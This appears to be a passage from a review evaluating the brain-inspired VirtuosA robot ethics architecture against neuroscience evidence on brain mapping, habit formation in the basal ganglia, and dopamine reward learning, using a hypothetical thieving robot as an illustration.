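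Researchers also disagree about what the basal ganglia contribute. Sibert and colleagues note that published models place them between perception and long-term memory for categorisation, between long-term memory and working memory for memory retrieval, and between working memory and action for action selection. These models could all be partly right, which would make it misleading to call the basal ganglia simply a habit centre.

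Morality is even more widely distributed. In 2012 Danilo Bzdok and colleagues pooled 247 imaging experiments on moral decisions, empathy and working out what other people think. The areas consistently active during moral decisions overlapped with those for empathy and, especially, for working out what others think. The team concluded that the brain probably has no network reserved for morality. This counts against any design with a single "conscience" module. The finding fits VirtuosA, which has no such module, but it also means that good conduct would depend on how the modules work together, which a list of regions and their jobs doesn't specify.

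### Neuroscience methods on a microprocessor

Neuroscientists rarely know the right answer in advance, so they cannot easily check whether their methods find it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) therefore studied a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502. This processor family was used in the Apple I, the Commodore 64 and an early Atari games console. Other researchers had already used microscope photographs of the chip to simulate all 3,510 of its transistors. Jonas and Kording had the simulated chip start up three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, and treated each game as a behaviour.

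In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording imitated brain damage by removing one transistor at a time from a simulated chip that ran three video games. In 1,565 cases the removal had no effect, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. The remaining 385 transistors mattered to some games but not others. The transistors carry out simple operations such as adding two numbers, and a game fails without one if it needs that operation. A researcher who knew nothing else about the chip might wrongly conclude that a transistor was specific to *Donkey Kong* because only that game failed without it.

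Jonas and Kording then looked for transistors whose switching tracked the brightness of the last pixel drawn on the screen, much as researchers look for neurons that respond to a particular sight. A few tracked it closely, but the five they present have no direct role in setting brightness. Averaging activity over patches of the chip, roughly as a brain scanner does, produced brain-like rhythms that were only by-products of the computation.

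Another method, Granger causality, tests whether the past of one signal helps to predict another. It correctly showed that the chip's registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which collects results. But in *Pitfall* it missed the influence in the other direction. A further analysis reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns and identified the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. The methods found real structure, but not enough for anyone to work out how the processor computes.

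Jonas and Kording stress that a brain is not a processor, and its areas may be more specialised than parts of this chip. They also tested only three complicated behaviours. They suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat one arithmetical operation, and good neuroscience experiments try to isolate a process in a similar way. The study therefore shows how a region can look essential to a behaviour, or closely tuned to it, without performing the function that the result suggests, but it doesn't show that any particular claim about the amygdala or the striatum is wrong. A mapping is safer when several methods support it than when it rests on a single kind of experiment.

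### Separating one function from the rest

Even if a region contributes to F, a designer may not be able to separate F from everything else. Jonas and Kording describe a demanding test, which is whether engineers could replace the region with an artificial part that takes the same inputs and produces the same outputs. Cochlear implants partly do this for the inner ear, where engineers know that the input is sound and that the output goes to the auditory nerve.

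The basal ganglia are harder to map onto a module because they form loops with the cortex, so their output changes the signals they receive next. If choosing an action depends on the whole loop, an artificial striatum performs only part of the function, and the rest of the robot has to do the work of the cortex and thalamus. Kurshan (2023) makes a broader version of this point in *From Pursuit of the Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach*, arguing that human morality combines signals about social norms, likely outcomes and other people's intentions, and depends on complex interactions among the brain's subsystems.

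Some people think the brain separates neatly into parts because they picture it as layers. In the 1960s and 1970s, the neuroscientist Paul MacLean developed the theory of the "triune brain", in which a reptilian core handles basic functions, a limbic system above it handles emotion, and the cortex on top handles language and reasoning. Under this theory, a robot designer could build an emotional machine first and then add a rational one to restrain it.

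*Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen, 2020) explains why specialists in brain evolution reject the triune brain theory. Animals branched from common ancestors rather than forming a ladder in which each species adds a part to the brain of the one below. Complex nervous systems evolved many times, including in octopuses. Evolution also tends to modify existing parts. A bat's wing is a modified forelimb, and the human cortex is a modified form of a structure that all vertebrates have. Every mammal, not only humans, has a prefrontal cortex. The basal ganglia are older than reptiles and were already present in the earliest jawed fish, according to Scientific American's *Revenge of the Lizard Brain*.

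The mistake is still common in psychology. Cesario and colleagues checked 20 introductory textbooks and found 14 that discussed brain evolution, only two of them accurately. They think the error also distorts research on self-control, because it makes taking a small treat now look like a failure of reason to control an animal impulse. If the person promising a larger treat later is unreliable, taking the small one now may be the better choice.

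Some cognitive architectures still borrow from evolutionary history. Kralik (2017), in *Architectural Design of Mind and Brain from an Evolutionary Perspective*, proposes nine levels of control circuits that run from innate responses through learned associations to abstract reasoning, with a separate system to monitor them. He is more careful than MacLean, because he dates each ability by when it became prominent, not when it first appeared, and describes the human cortex as having grown by adding areas similar to those it already had. But his levels still follow what he takes to be the brain's evolutionary order, so the criticism applies at least in part.

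Georgia Tech's *The Myth of the ‘Lizard Brain’* describes a study of 182 species in which Nabil Imam's team found that the parts of the limbic system grow and shrink together across species, and that the neocortex (most of the human cortex) tends to be smaller where they are larger. The nine-banded armadillo, which relies on smell, has a large limbic system, while the neocortex dominates in the squirrel monkey, which relies on sight. The team explains these divisions by differences in wiring. The neocortex arranges information as maps, with neighbouring fingers represented side by side, whereas limbic circuits use scattered patterns that suit smells and memories. When the team simulated evolution with artificial networks, rewarding smell made the scattered circuits expand and rewarding vision made them shrink. The limbic system may therefore be a real unit, but its parts share a style of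 wiring that serves smell, memory and navigation as well as emotion, so a designer who copied it as "the emotion layer" would have misread what they have in common.

VirtuosA does not depend on the layered picture, because its modules all post ideas to the same working memory and differ only in weight. Putting one controller above another can still be good engineering, but evolution doesn't justify it.

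### From the right function to good conduct

The easiest premise to check is that a module computes F, because a programmer can run the module and compare its outputs with a description of F. Nobody can do this yet for VirtuosA. Crook and Corneli suggest several kinds of software for some modules, which would not all behave alike. For example, a hand-written evaluation function for the emotion centre would give the same tag every time, while a regression model would change its tags with experience.

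A module can also compute F perfectly and make the robot behave worse, as R1's reward and habit centres do when it learns to mug R2. People can become practised thieves through the same processes. Reward learning and habit support good conduct only when something else (upbringing, attachment, law, a conscience) directs them, so a designer has to copy or replace that guidance as well.

A function that reliably helps people might not help a robot. Fear of injury makes people careful partly because their bodies can hurt, and it can help them understand why others are afraid. A robot that receives a negative reward for collisions might avoid them without gaining any of that understanding. Kurshan would abandon the resemblance to the human brain and have engineers build moral processing into every level of an AI system, aiming for more reliable judgement than people have.

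### The Common Model of Cognition

The best reply to these objections is that some mappings yield predictions and have survived tests. The leading example is the Common Model of Cognition, which John Laird, Christian Lebiere and Paul Rosenbloom published in 2017 to summarize what several decades of work on cognitive architectures had in common. They defined its five components by function: perception, action, working memory, long-term memory and procedural memory, which stores knowledge of what to do in a given situation. Other researchers later paired each component with brain areas, including the prefrontal cortex for working memory and the basal ganglia for procedural memory.

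Stocco, Sibert and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Human Connectome Data*, tested this mapping on brain scans from 200 people doing seven kinds of task. They compared the Common Model with six rival ways of connecting the same five regions. In three, information passes up a hierarchy from perception to action, while in the other three it all goes through one central hub.

They used a method called dynamic causal modelling, which represents activity in the regions by the equation

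dy/dt = Ay + Cx

Here y is the activity in the five regions, x describes events in the experiment, such as a picture appearing, and C sets how strongly those events drive each region. Matrix A contains the strength of every connection between regions. Each architecture specifies which entries in A must be zero. If the basal ganglia are the hub, for example, perception cannot influence working memory directly, so the entry for that connection is zero. A computer adjusts the remaining strengths so that the predicted scanner signal matches the real one as closely as possible, with a penalty for complexity. The Common Model outperformed all six alternatives by a wide margin on every task.

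Sibert and colleagues repeated the comparison with 168 people resting in the scanner, and the Common Model again outperformed its rivals. Assuming everyone has the same architecture, the odds in its favour exceeded 10²⁵⁰ to 1 against each rival. The figure is so large because the evidence is multiplied across people, and an average factor of about 31 per person would produce it. When the team allowed architectures to differ between people, the probability that the Common Model was the most common one was 96.4%, which is still strong support but easier to believe.

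The method can only rank the architectures that researchers give it, as Sibert and colleagues acknowledge, so a better one may be missing from the list. Hake, Sibert and Stocco (2021), in *Inferring a cognitive architecture from multi-task neuroimaging data*, tried to avoid this limitation by inferring the connections from the scans without a list of candidates. The resulting network shared many connections with the Common Model, but they used Granger causality, which gave a mixture of right and wrong results on the microprocessor.

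*Less Than the Sum of its Parts* (Steffen and Sibert, 2025) reports a more serious problem. It used scans of 100 people from the same collection to test how well the Common Model predicted each region separately. During the scans, the volunteers did a social task, watching moving shapes and judging whether the shapes were interacting. The Common Model again beat its rivals overall, but for most regions its predictions were often no better than a flat line at the region's average activity.

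| Component | People, out of 100, for whom the prediction beat a flat line |
|---|---|
| Perception | 94 |
| Working memory | 54 |
| Action | 45 |
| Procedural memory (basal ganglia) | 9 |
| Long-term memory | 5 |

All five predictions beat the flat line in only two people. The basal ganglia are small, deep and hard to scan, so the mapping could still be correct. They may also have been equally active in every condition, so that the method had no change to detect. Either way, the favorable overall result provides little evidence about the basal ganglia, which matter most to a designer who wants a habit module.

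Steffen and Sibert also suspect that the Common Model may have won partly because it has slightly more connections than its rivals. The penalty for complexity should correct for this, but nobody has checked that it works when several regions fit so badly. This matters most for the closest rival, which also has working memory as its hub. Going by Sibert and colleagues' description, the Common Model is roughly that rival plus a direct link from perception to action. Steffen and Sibert propose comparing the Common Model with randomly connected models of equal complexity. If the random models did just as well, the Common Model's particular connections would not explain its success. Steffen and Sibert do not think their results invalidate the earlier ones.

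Even a complete success would have supported VirtuosA only partially, because the original Common Model has no component for emotion and judging whether shapes interact involves no moral choice. Rosenbloom and colleagues described several ways to add an emotion component in 2024, and researchers have begun comparing them on scans from the same project.

### Spaun and the evidence from single neurons

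Spaun's mapping is more detailed than the Common Model's. Chris Eliasmith and his team at the University of Waterloo published it in 2012. Its 2.5 million simulated neurons are grouped to represent areas such as the prefrontal cortex, the basal ganglia and the thalamus. The same network can recognise a handwritten digit, remember a list, complete a number sequence and write its answer with a simulated arm. Like people, it remembers the beginning and end of a list better than the middle.

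Because Spaun has simulated neurons, researchers can also compare it with recordings from animals. Terrence Stewart, Trevor Bekolay and Eliasmith trained a version of its basal ganglia circuit to learn which of two options was more rewarding, and compared it with recordings from the ventral striatum of rats doing a similar task. The model learned at about the same rate as the rats, and its simulated neurons fired in similar patterns around choice and reward. A mismatch in either would have counted against the model, so the comparison was a fair test of the algorithm and, to some extent, the wiring.

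Spaun follows known pathways between brain regions, but its designers calculated the strengths of individual connections so that each group of neurons would perform a chosen computation. It also has no amygdala, and its tasks involve no other people. Its success therefore lends some support to a brain-like module for choosing rewarded actions, but none to an artificial amygdala or a robot that learns kindness.

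VirtuosA has no simulated neurons, but a programmer could put it to a similar test. After R1 had learned its routines, the programmer could switch off the habit centre and see whether R1 made the same kinds of mistakes as people with damaged basal ganglia.

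## Habit: the basal ganglia and automatic action

VirtuosA depends on habit more than on anything else, because Crook and Corneli expect most good behaviour to come from character built through repetition. Psychologists define "habit" more strictly than most people do, and their definition leaves out much of what makes a kind habit admirable.

### What counts as a habit

In the strict sense, a habit is a response that has a trigger and persists after its outcome is no longer wanted. According to *Habits and Goals in Human Behavior* (Wood, Mazar and Neal, 2021), the trigger develops as people repeat what a particular setting has often rewarded, until eventually the setting brings the response to mind directly, without any goal. Experimenters can measure whether the response persists.

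Like a habit, a reflex such as the knee jerk has a trigger, but it doesn't have to be learned. A skill is an ability to do something well. A skilled typist can type whatever sentence she wants, while nail-biting is a habit that takes no skill. Doing something often doesn't necessarily make it a habit. Someone who buys coffee every morning may do so because she wants it each time, and if she stops the day her doctor advises it, buying coffee was probably never a habit in the strict sense.

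Aristotle's account of virtue also begins with repetition, but in the *Nicomachean Ethics* a just act shows a just character only if the person knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and acts from a settled disposition. *The Virtuous Machine* (2018), which applies Aristotle to machine ethics, stresses that for him practical wisdom controls desire, and virtue lies in using all of one's mental abilities well. It concludes that engineers are unlikely to succeed by adding a separate ethics module to a finished system. Habit in the psychologist's sense could supply the settled disposition but not the choice, because an action that continues after its result has stopped mattering does not depend on any reason for doing it.

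### Testing whether an action is a habit

The standard test for habit is outcome devaluation. An experimenter trains an animal to do something for a reward, makes the reward worthless, and checks whether the animal still does it. In an experiment published by the psychologist Christopher Adams in 1982, rats pressed a lever for sugar pellets until they had earned either 100 or 500. Adams then put some of the rats off the pellets by giving them an injection that made them ill after eating. When these rats returned to the lever, those that had earned 100 pellets pressed less than rats that still liked the pellets, while those that had earned 500 kept pressing.

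The lever delivers no pellets during the final stage. If it did, a rat could learn that pressing now leads to something unpleasant, and the experiment would measure that new learning instead of the old habit.

A second test, contingency degradation, keeps the reward valuable but makes the action pointless, because the experimenter gives the reward just as often when the animal does nothing.

Both tests identify a habit by insensitivity to the outcome, which can have other causes. *Kicking the habit* (2018) re-examined a test used in earlier experiments on people. Alternative tests showed that participants knew enough about the outcomes for that knowledge to have controlled their seemingly habitual behaviour, which casts doubt on whether they had acted from habit.

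### The caudate and the putamen

Rats provide the clearest evidence about where habits form. Their striatum is a single mass, in which the inner part (the dorsomedial striatum) corresponds roughly to the human caudate and the outer part (the dorsolateral striatum) to the putamen. In experiments published in 2004 and 2005, Henry Yin, Barbara Knowlton, Bernard Balleine and colleagues damaged one part or the other. Rats with damage to the outer part still pressed the lever less when the reward lost its value, even after training that normally produces a habit. Rats with damage to the rear of the inner part kept pressing despite the loss of value, even after training that normally leaves rats sensitive to the outcome. Each kind of damage spared the ability that the other removed, so a general problem with movement or memory cannot explain both results.

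Human brain scans suggest a similar division. In 2009 Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues had volunteers press buttons for snacks over one day or three, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. Those with three days of practice kept pressing for the unwanted snack, and activity at the back of the putamen had increased over their training. *Compulsivity in Alcohol Use Disorder and Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* describes human habit formation as a shift from circuits that include the caudate to circuits that include the back of the putamen. It also reports that the strength of the fibres linking the caudate to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex predicts how flexibly people pursue goals. *Model-free decision making is prioritized when learning to avoid harming others* (Lockwood, Klein-Flügge and colleagues, 2020) summarises earlier imaging as associating the caudate with model-based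 learning and the putamen with model-free learning.

VirtuosA assigns automatic actions to the putamen, which fits this evidence. It also assigns automatic thoughts to the caudate, but the evidence mostly doesn't support this. Its caudate module adds whatever idea has usually come next, which is nearly the opposite of the ability the rats lost after lesions to the inner striatum.

Crook and Corneli had a reason for the assignment. One of the two works they cite for it reviews the brain basis of obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD), and research on OCD has linked the caudate to intrusive thoughts. People with OCD have recurring unwanted thoughts and often perform repetitive acts to relieve the anxiety. *Neuroimaging predictors of treatment response in anxiety disorders* outlines a model in which the caudate malfunctions and the thalamus no longer filters signals properly. The orbitofrontal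 cortex then becomes overactive, which may cause the intrusive thoughts. Several studies have found that abnormal activity in these areas subsides after successful treatment. *From Thought to Action* describes a 2005 version of the model in which the loop between the orbitofrontal cortex and the striatum helps people acquire automatic patterns of thinking as well as behaviour.

It gives VirtuosA's module only limited support. In the first model, a failing caudate causes intrusive thoughts, but this does not imply that a healthy caudate stores useful sequences of ideas. *Imbalance between the caudate and putamen connectivity in obsessive–compulsive disorder* traces the imbalance in patients to abnormal caudate connections, and finds that patients with higher caudate connectivity are worse at switching between tasks. That looks at least as much like impaired flexible control as like an overactive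 habit of thought. *Repeating patterns* links compulsivity to raised caudate activity while people perform habits, but a scan cannot show whether the caudate is driving the habit or opposing it.

Researchers also disagree about whether compulsions are habits. Many patients call them unwanted habits and know that they achieve little, as *Mapping Compulsivity in the DSM-5 Obsessive Compulsive and Related Disorders* notes. An older hypothesis treats compulsions as goal-directed acts that patients perform to prevent something they fear.

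The caudate gives VirtuosA a neuroscientific reason for splitting the habit centre into one module for thoughts and another for actions, but a programmer could remove the term "caudate" without changing any code.

### Stored value or repetition alone

How a habit forms matters more to a robot's designer than where it forms, because the learning rule determines how to remove the habit later. There are two main accounts of how habits form.

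On the first, a habit is a product of model-free learning. For a choice with no later steps, the Q-learning rule shortens to

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r − Q(s, a)]

*Model-Based and Model-Free Social Cognition* uses this account to study how people form attitudes towards each other.

Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig (2019), in *Habits without Values*, revive an older view in which taking an action directly strengthens the tendency to take it again. A simple version of their rule is

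H(s, a) ← H(s, a) + α [A − H(s, a)]

where H(s, a) is the strength of the habit, and A is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for every other action. Reward does not appear anywhere in it. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals*, which uses a rule of the same form, points out that habit strength rises quickly at first and then levels off, as it does when people rate their own developing habits.

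Suppose R1, the novice robot on VirtuosA's construction site, robs R2 ten times and earns 10 each time. With α at 0.2 and both quantities starting at 0, the two rules give these invented results:

| What happens | Stored value of mugging | Repetition strength of mugging |
|---|---|---|
| Ten muggings that pay 10 each | 8.9 | 0.89 |
| Then five more that pay nothing | 2.9 | 0.96 |
| Or, instead, five encounters in which R1 helps R2 | 8.9 | 0.29 |

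A habit based on stored value weakens when the action is no longer rewarded, but stays the same if R1 merely does something else. If R1 instead forms a habit of mugging through repetition, even unrewarded muggings strengthen it, and it weakens only when R1 acts differently.

Adams's experiment cannot decide between the accounts, because a model-free learner also keeps pressing at first. Their predictions differ only later, as unrewarded presses accumulate. *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab* argues that model-free learning may help to create habits but, because it is driven entirely by reward, has little in common with habitual behaviour. In a chapter on the same problem, Miller, Ludvig and colleagues trace the repetition view to early psychologists including William James and Edward Thorndike.

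Some recent human data support repetition as a source of habit. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure* fitted a computational model to people's choices and concluded that they had learned habitual sequences through repetition only, with more repetitions producing stronger habits. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* also found a bias towards repeating past choices that did not depend directly on past rewards. It claims only that such a bias could contribute to habits, which seems right, because a mild preference for repeating choices is very different from continuing an action after it has lost its purpose.

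### A dopamine signal for repeated actions

If the brain uses a repetition rule, it should contain a signal that compares the action taken with the action expected. Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025), in *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, looked for one in mice. An action prediction error is the difference

δ = a − A(s)

where a represents the action taken and A(s) is how strongly situation s already predicts it. The learner then increases A(s) by a fraction of δ, which is the repetition rule in different notation.

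Each mouse put its nose into a central port, heard half a second of overlapping tones, and went to a port on the left or right depending on whether the tones were mostly high or mostly low. A correct choice earned a drop of water. Meanwhile, the researchers measured dopamine, a chemical messenger, in the ventral striatum and in the tail of the striatum, its rearmost part.

Dopamine in the ventral striatum tracked reward, but in the tail of the striatum it rose when the mouse moved towards the side opposite the recording site and hardly responded to the water reward. This movement signal shrank over training, as each sound came to predict the mouse's choice. It grew again when the researchers replaced a familiar sound with white noise, so that the usual movement followed an unfamiliar cue. An unexpectedly large reward, or none, did not significantly change the signal.

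To test whether the signal drives learning, the researchers used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum when a sound called for a particular choice. The mice gradually became more likely to make that choice. The stimulation did not change the choice on the same trial, so it seems to have worked through learning rather than by immediately biasing the animal toward one side. Stimulation at the moment of reward had no such effect.

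The tail also took over gradually. Silencing its output cells had no significant effect early in training, but the effect grew once the mice chose correctly more than about 65% of the time. In expert mice, silencing the tail impaired performance, whereas silencing the dorsomedial striatum did not.

A simulation suggests why a brain would need both action prediction errors and reward prediction errors. A learner with only action prediction errors never mastered the task, because it started by choosing at random and kept repeating its earlier choices. A learner with only reward prediction errors succeeded, but one with both learned faster. It first found the right action through reward, and repetition then made that action stable.

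R1 learns to mug R2 in much the same way. It discovers mugging through reward during its exploration phase, and its habit centre then records the actions it repeats. Both modules of the habit centre follow the repetition account, because Crook and Corneli's description of their learning has no term for the size of the reward.

By the strict definition, VirtuosA's automatic actions are closer to skills than to habits, because a goal in working memory triggers them. If R1 dropped the goal of stealing, it would not use its practised moves. Any true habit would have to come from the automatic-thoughts module, which could keep generating the idea of stealing long after stealing stopped being rewarded.

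The mouse experiments are limited as evidence about habit. Most groups had about five to ten animals, and the main experiments did not include outcome devaluation, so they show a mechanism that could produce habits but not that these mice had formed one. The tail of the striatum also responds to threats, and Greenstreet and colleagues themselves found responses to reward just in front of it, in the rear of the dorsolateral striatum. *Striatal dopamine signals reflect perceived cue–action–outcome associations in mice* reports that dopamine in the dorsolateral striatum most closely resembled errors in the *value* of actions, including dips after disappointing outcomes. The brain may well use both rules in different places.

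The results also weaken the objection to VirtuosA's use of the caudate. The tail of a mouse's striatum corresponds to the tail of the caudate in primates, where links between a stimulus and an action can last for more than 100 days without reinforcement. So part of the caudate appears to store habits, but these are habits of movement, such as turning the eyes in response to a sight, and not automatic thoughts.

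### The trouble with inducing habits in people

Extra training can make rats insensitive to outcomes, but experimenters have struggled to produce the same effect in people. de Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, report five failed attempts. Four laboratories later ran a preregistered joint experiment and found no statistical evidence that longer training made people's actions more habitual overall. Gardner (2024), in *What is habit and how can it be used*, adds that the persistence seen in laboratory animals does not reliably appear in people's everyday lives.

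A few days of pressing buttons may be too little practice compared with years of locking the same front door. Volunteers also know they are in an experiment and tend to pay attention. Robert Hardwick and colleagues offered another explanation in 2019. They had people practise linking symbols to keys, then changed some of the links. The volunteers usually pressed the correct new key when they had time to think, but often pressed the old one when they had to respond within a fraction of a second. Hardwick's team concluded that a habit may prepare a response without starting it, which leaves time to replace it with one that serves the person's goal. An ordinary devaluation test lets people take their time, so it could miss such a habit.

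VirtuosA already works roughly like this, since its executive centre can promote a better idea before a habit leads to action. A programmer could imitate Hardwick's experiment by varying how many cycles R1 has before it must move, and the old habit should reappear when the deadline is short. The failures in the laboratory still matter for the design, because if people override most of their habits when they have a moment to think, a robot with a heavily weighted habit centre would act from habit more often than the people it imitates.

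### Robots with artificial basal ganglia

Engineers have put artificial basal ganglia into robots for more than twenty years, but mainly to choose between actions rather than to form habits. Much of this work uses a model that Kevin Gurney, Tony Prescott and Peter Redgrave published in 2001. In the model, each available action has a strength that depends on the robot's needs and on what it senses. The basal ganglia inhibit all actions by default. The circuit reduces the inhibition on the strongest action and maintains or increases it on the others, so only the strongest goes ahead.

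Prescott and colleagues tested the model in 2006 on a small wheeled robot with a gripper. The task, based on the behaviour of a hungry rat in an unfamiliar place, required the robot to switch between following walls, looking for cylinders that stood in for food, picking them up and putting them down. The robot selected appropriate actions over a wide range of conditions, but when several actions competed strongly, its behaviour sometimes broke down in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals with conflicting motivations.

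In 2003 a team led by Benoît Girard, which included Gurney and Prescott, compared the model with a simpler program on a robot that had to keep its energy up to "survive". The simpler program always picked the strongest action at that instant. With the basal ganglia model, the robot dithered less and used less energy, partly because feedback in the loop made it stick with an action it had begun. This is evidence that copying a brain circuit can improve a robot, although a programmer could also reduce dithering by adding a small bonus for the current action.

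In *Cognitive Architecture and Software Environment for the Design and Experimentation*, Nallapu and Alexandre extend the idea to four loops that control a simulated agent in the video game *Minecraft*. One loop chooses between hunger and thirst, another picks an object, a third turns the agent towards it, and the last moves the agent to it. All four use the same kind of circuit, and each keeps its choice active until the agent senses that it has reached the goal. The agent does not acquire habits, because the researchers left learning through dopamine for later work.

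None of these projects tests VirtuosA's habit centre, because they give the basal ganglia a different role. VirtuosA makes choices mostly through competition in working memory, while its artificial basal ganglia supply learned routines. In *Brain-inspired Cognitive Architectures for Robotics*, Prescott (2025) still counts how the brain's layers of control coordinate perception and action among the most challenging questions in science.

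### Good and bad habits when circumstances change

A habit can be morally useful because it is fast and requires no reasoning each time. Lockwood and colleagues asked 36 people to learn which pictures led to painful electric shocks, either for themselves or for a stranger. On a scale from 0 (purely model-free) to 1 (purely model-based), people averaged 0.55 when protecting themselves and 0.45 when protecting the stranger. They were more inclined to abandon a choice that had just hurt the stranger, even when an unlikely event had led to the shock. One possible explanation is that social life works better when people avoid harming each other automatically. The experiment was too short to create habits in the strict sense. The brain signals that distinguished the stranger from the self also appeared in the thalamus and caudate, not in the putamen, where a simple mapping of habit to brain regions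 would place them.

The same quickness causes trouble when R1 applies a good habit in a new situation. Suppose R1 has learned to repair R2 whenever R2 stops moving, and a technician switches R2 off to free its jammed gripper by hand. The situation resembles those R1 learned from, so its habit centre proposes a repair, but restarting R2 could crush the technician's fingers. A person with practical wisdom would see that the reason for helping no longer applied. R1 would have to reach that conclusion through its thought centre or executive centre, then override the habit before it acted. Further practice at repairs would make this harder, since practice strengthens the response without teaching R1 what repairs are for. A programmer could train R1 to hold back when a person is nearby, but that covers only the exceptions the programmer thought of, which is the difficulty that led Crook and Corneli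 away from fixed rules.

A bad habit can outlive its reward. Suppose the site's managers stop paying R1 for stolen loads. If the habit consists of stored value, R1 stops after robbing R2 several more times without reward. If repetition built the habit, those robberies strengthen it. Kind acts would weaken it, but perhaps slowly. *Theory-based habit modeling for enhancing behavior prediction in behavior change support systems* describes a repetition model in which an abandoned habit fades more slowly than it grew.

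Because VirtuosA's habit centre learns by repetition, a penalty for theft would work best early, while reward still determines which actions R1 repeats. Once mugging has become a habit, a penalty can affect R1's behaviour only through the other modules. To change the habit, R1 would still have to act differently many times, perhaps with the mentor robot leading it through repairs.

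## Reward: the striatum, dopamine and learned value

Crook and Corneli map VirtuosA's reward centre to the striatum and propose to build it with Q-learning. A penalty for theft would act on VirtuosA through this centre. The mapping has unusually good support, because some brain cells respond much as the error term in Q-learning would. But a module that copied those cells faithfully could still learn to steal, because the learning rule works the same way whether a reward is gained honestly or dishonestly.

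### Reward, expectation, pleasure and wanting

Researchers use "reward" for several things that a robot designer needs to distinguish. In reinforcement learning, a reward is a number that the designer attaches to an event, such as 1 for a delivery. A learned expectation is the program's estimate of future rewards, which may be wrong. Pleasure, or liking, is the enjoyment of something while it lasts. Wanting is the motivation that makes an animal pursue something.

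Liking and wanting usually go together, but Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson separated them in rats. After they used a toxin to destroy nearly all the dopamine in the striatum, the rats stopped seeking food and would have starved next to it. Yet the rats still licked their lips when sugar water was put on their tongues, as rats normally do at a sweet taste. So dopamine seems to matter more for wanting than for liking.

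VirtuosA's reward centre stores only expectations. The designer supplies the rewards, and nothing in the design corresponds to pleasure. The closest thing to wanting is an idea's activation in working memory.

### Temporal-difference learning

Temporal-difference learning estimates how much reward will follow from a situation. After each step, the learner corrects its estimate:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

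V(s) is the stored value of state s, the discounted reward the learner expects from there on. As in Q-learning, r is the reward on this step, s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, α is the learning rate, and the part in brackets is the reward prediction error.

Q-learning applies the same kind of correction to the stored value of each action, Q(s, a), instead of the value of the state, V. R1 needs Q because it has to choose what to do, whereas V is enough for an animal that only has to wait for food.

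Suppose a monkey hears a tone at an unpredictable moment and receives juice worth 1 on the next step. With γ at 0.9, temporal-difference learning gives these illustrative errors:

| Event | Error before training | Error after training |
|---|---|---|
| The tone sounds | 0 | +0.9 |
| The juice arrives | +1 | 0 |
| The juice fails to arrive | 0 | −1 |

With training, the positive prediction error moves from the juice to the tone. The monkey cannot predict the tone, so hearing it still raises the monkey's expectation of reward. The juice no longer produces a positive error because the monkey already expects it after the tone.

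### Dopamine neurons and prediction errors

In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* that recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys fit this pattern. These neurons lie in the midbrain and release dopamine in the striatum and elsewhere. At first they fired in a burst when juice arrived unexpectedly. Once a monkey had learned that a signal predicted juice, they fired at the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not come, their firing dropped at about the time it was due.

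Recordings alone cannot show that these bursts cause learning. Elizabeth Steinberg, Patricia Janak and colleagues tested this in 2013 using an effect called blocking. If a rat already knows that one cue predicts sugar, it learns little about a second cue added alongside the first, because the sugar is no surprise. When Steinberg's team used light to activate dopamine neurons as the sugar arrived, the rats did learn about the second cue, apparently because the artificial burst replaced the missing prediction error.

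### The challenge from backward learning

Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues disputed this interpretation in their 2022 paper *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations*. They proposed that animals learn backwards, by working out what usually came before a reward. Suppose a bell rings ten times a day and food follows one of the rings. A forward learner would record that food follows a ring 10% of the time. A backward learner would record that a ring preceded every meal, and could then calculate the 10% figure from how often rings and meals occur.

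In one of their tests, mice that were new to the apparatus received drops of sugar water at random times. The dopamine response grew over time, which fits the backward account. On the standard account, it should have been largest at first and then shrunk as the mice came to expect sugar in that place. The team concluded that dopamine indicates which events are likely causes of reward and only sometimes resembles a prediction error.

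Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied in 2025 with an experiment in which an odour predicted a reward for mice. The dopamine response to the odour fell when the researchers added rewards without warning, but not when a different odour came before the added rewards. Jeong's model could not explain the difference, but temporal-difference learning could, provided that it represented the time between trials in a suitable way. This condition makes the standard theory harder to refute, because a modeller can often make it fit the results by changing how the learner divides up time. Qian's team partly answered this worry by training neural networks on the task. The networks developed similar representations without anyone designing them.

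In 2026 Namboodiri's laboratory published further evidence for the backward account. Mice learned more from each pairing of cue and reward when the rewards were further apart, so removing as many as 19 of 20 pairings over a fixed period did not change how much they learned overall. A standard learner with a fixed α would have learned far less from the one remaining pairing.

Other recent work suggests that dopamine neurons do not all send the same signal. The action prediction errors that Greenstreet and colleagues found in the tail of the striatum are one example. In 2025 Paul Masset, Uchida and colleagues reported that individual dopamine neurons in mice discount delayed rewards at different rates, as if each had its own γ. That year, Margarida Sousa, Joseph Paton and colleagues also found that dopamine neurons together carry information about the size and timing of future rewards. These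 results extend the idea of prediction errors more than they contradict it, but they do not fit a module with a single error and a single γ.

If Jeong's account is right, VirtuosA's reward centre shares a function with the brain's dopamine system but uses a different algorithm. Giving R1 the algorithm Jeong describes would not make it any more honest, because learning by looking back from each reward to what preceded it would link R1's quickest deliveries to the robberies that usually came before them.

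### Long-term and immediate reward

VirtuosA places long-term reward in the striatum and immediate reward in the amygdala. Crook and Corneli cite no study of how brains handle delayed reward to support this division.

Some research supports their choice for the striatum. In 2001 Rudolf Cardinal and colleagues damaged the core of the nucleus accumbens, part of the ventral striatum, in rats that could choose between a small reward now and a larger one later. These rats mostly took the small reward, so this area seems to help animals wait for a larger one.

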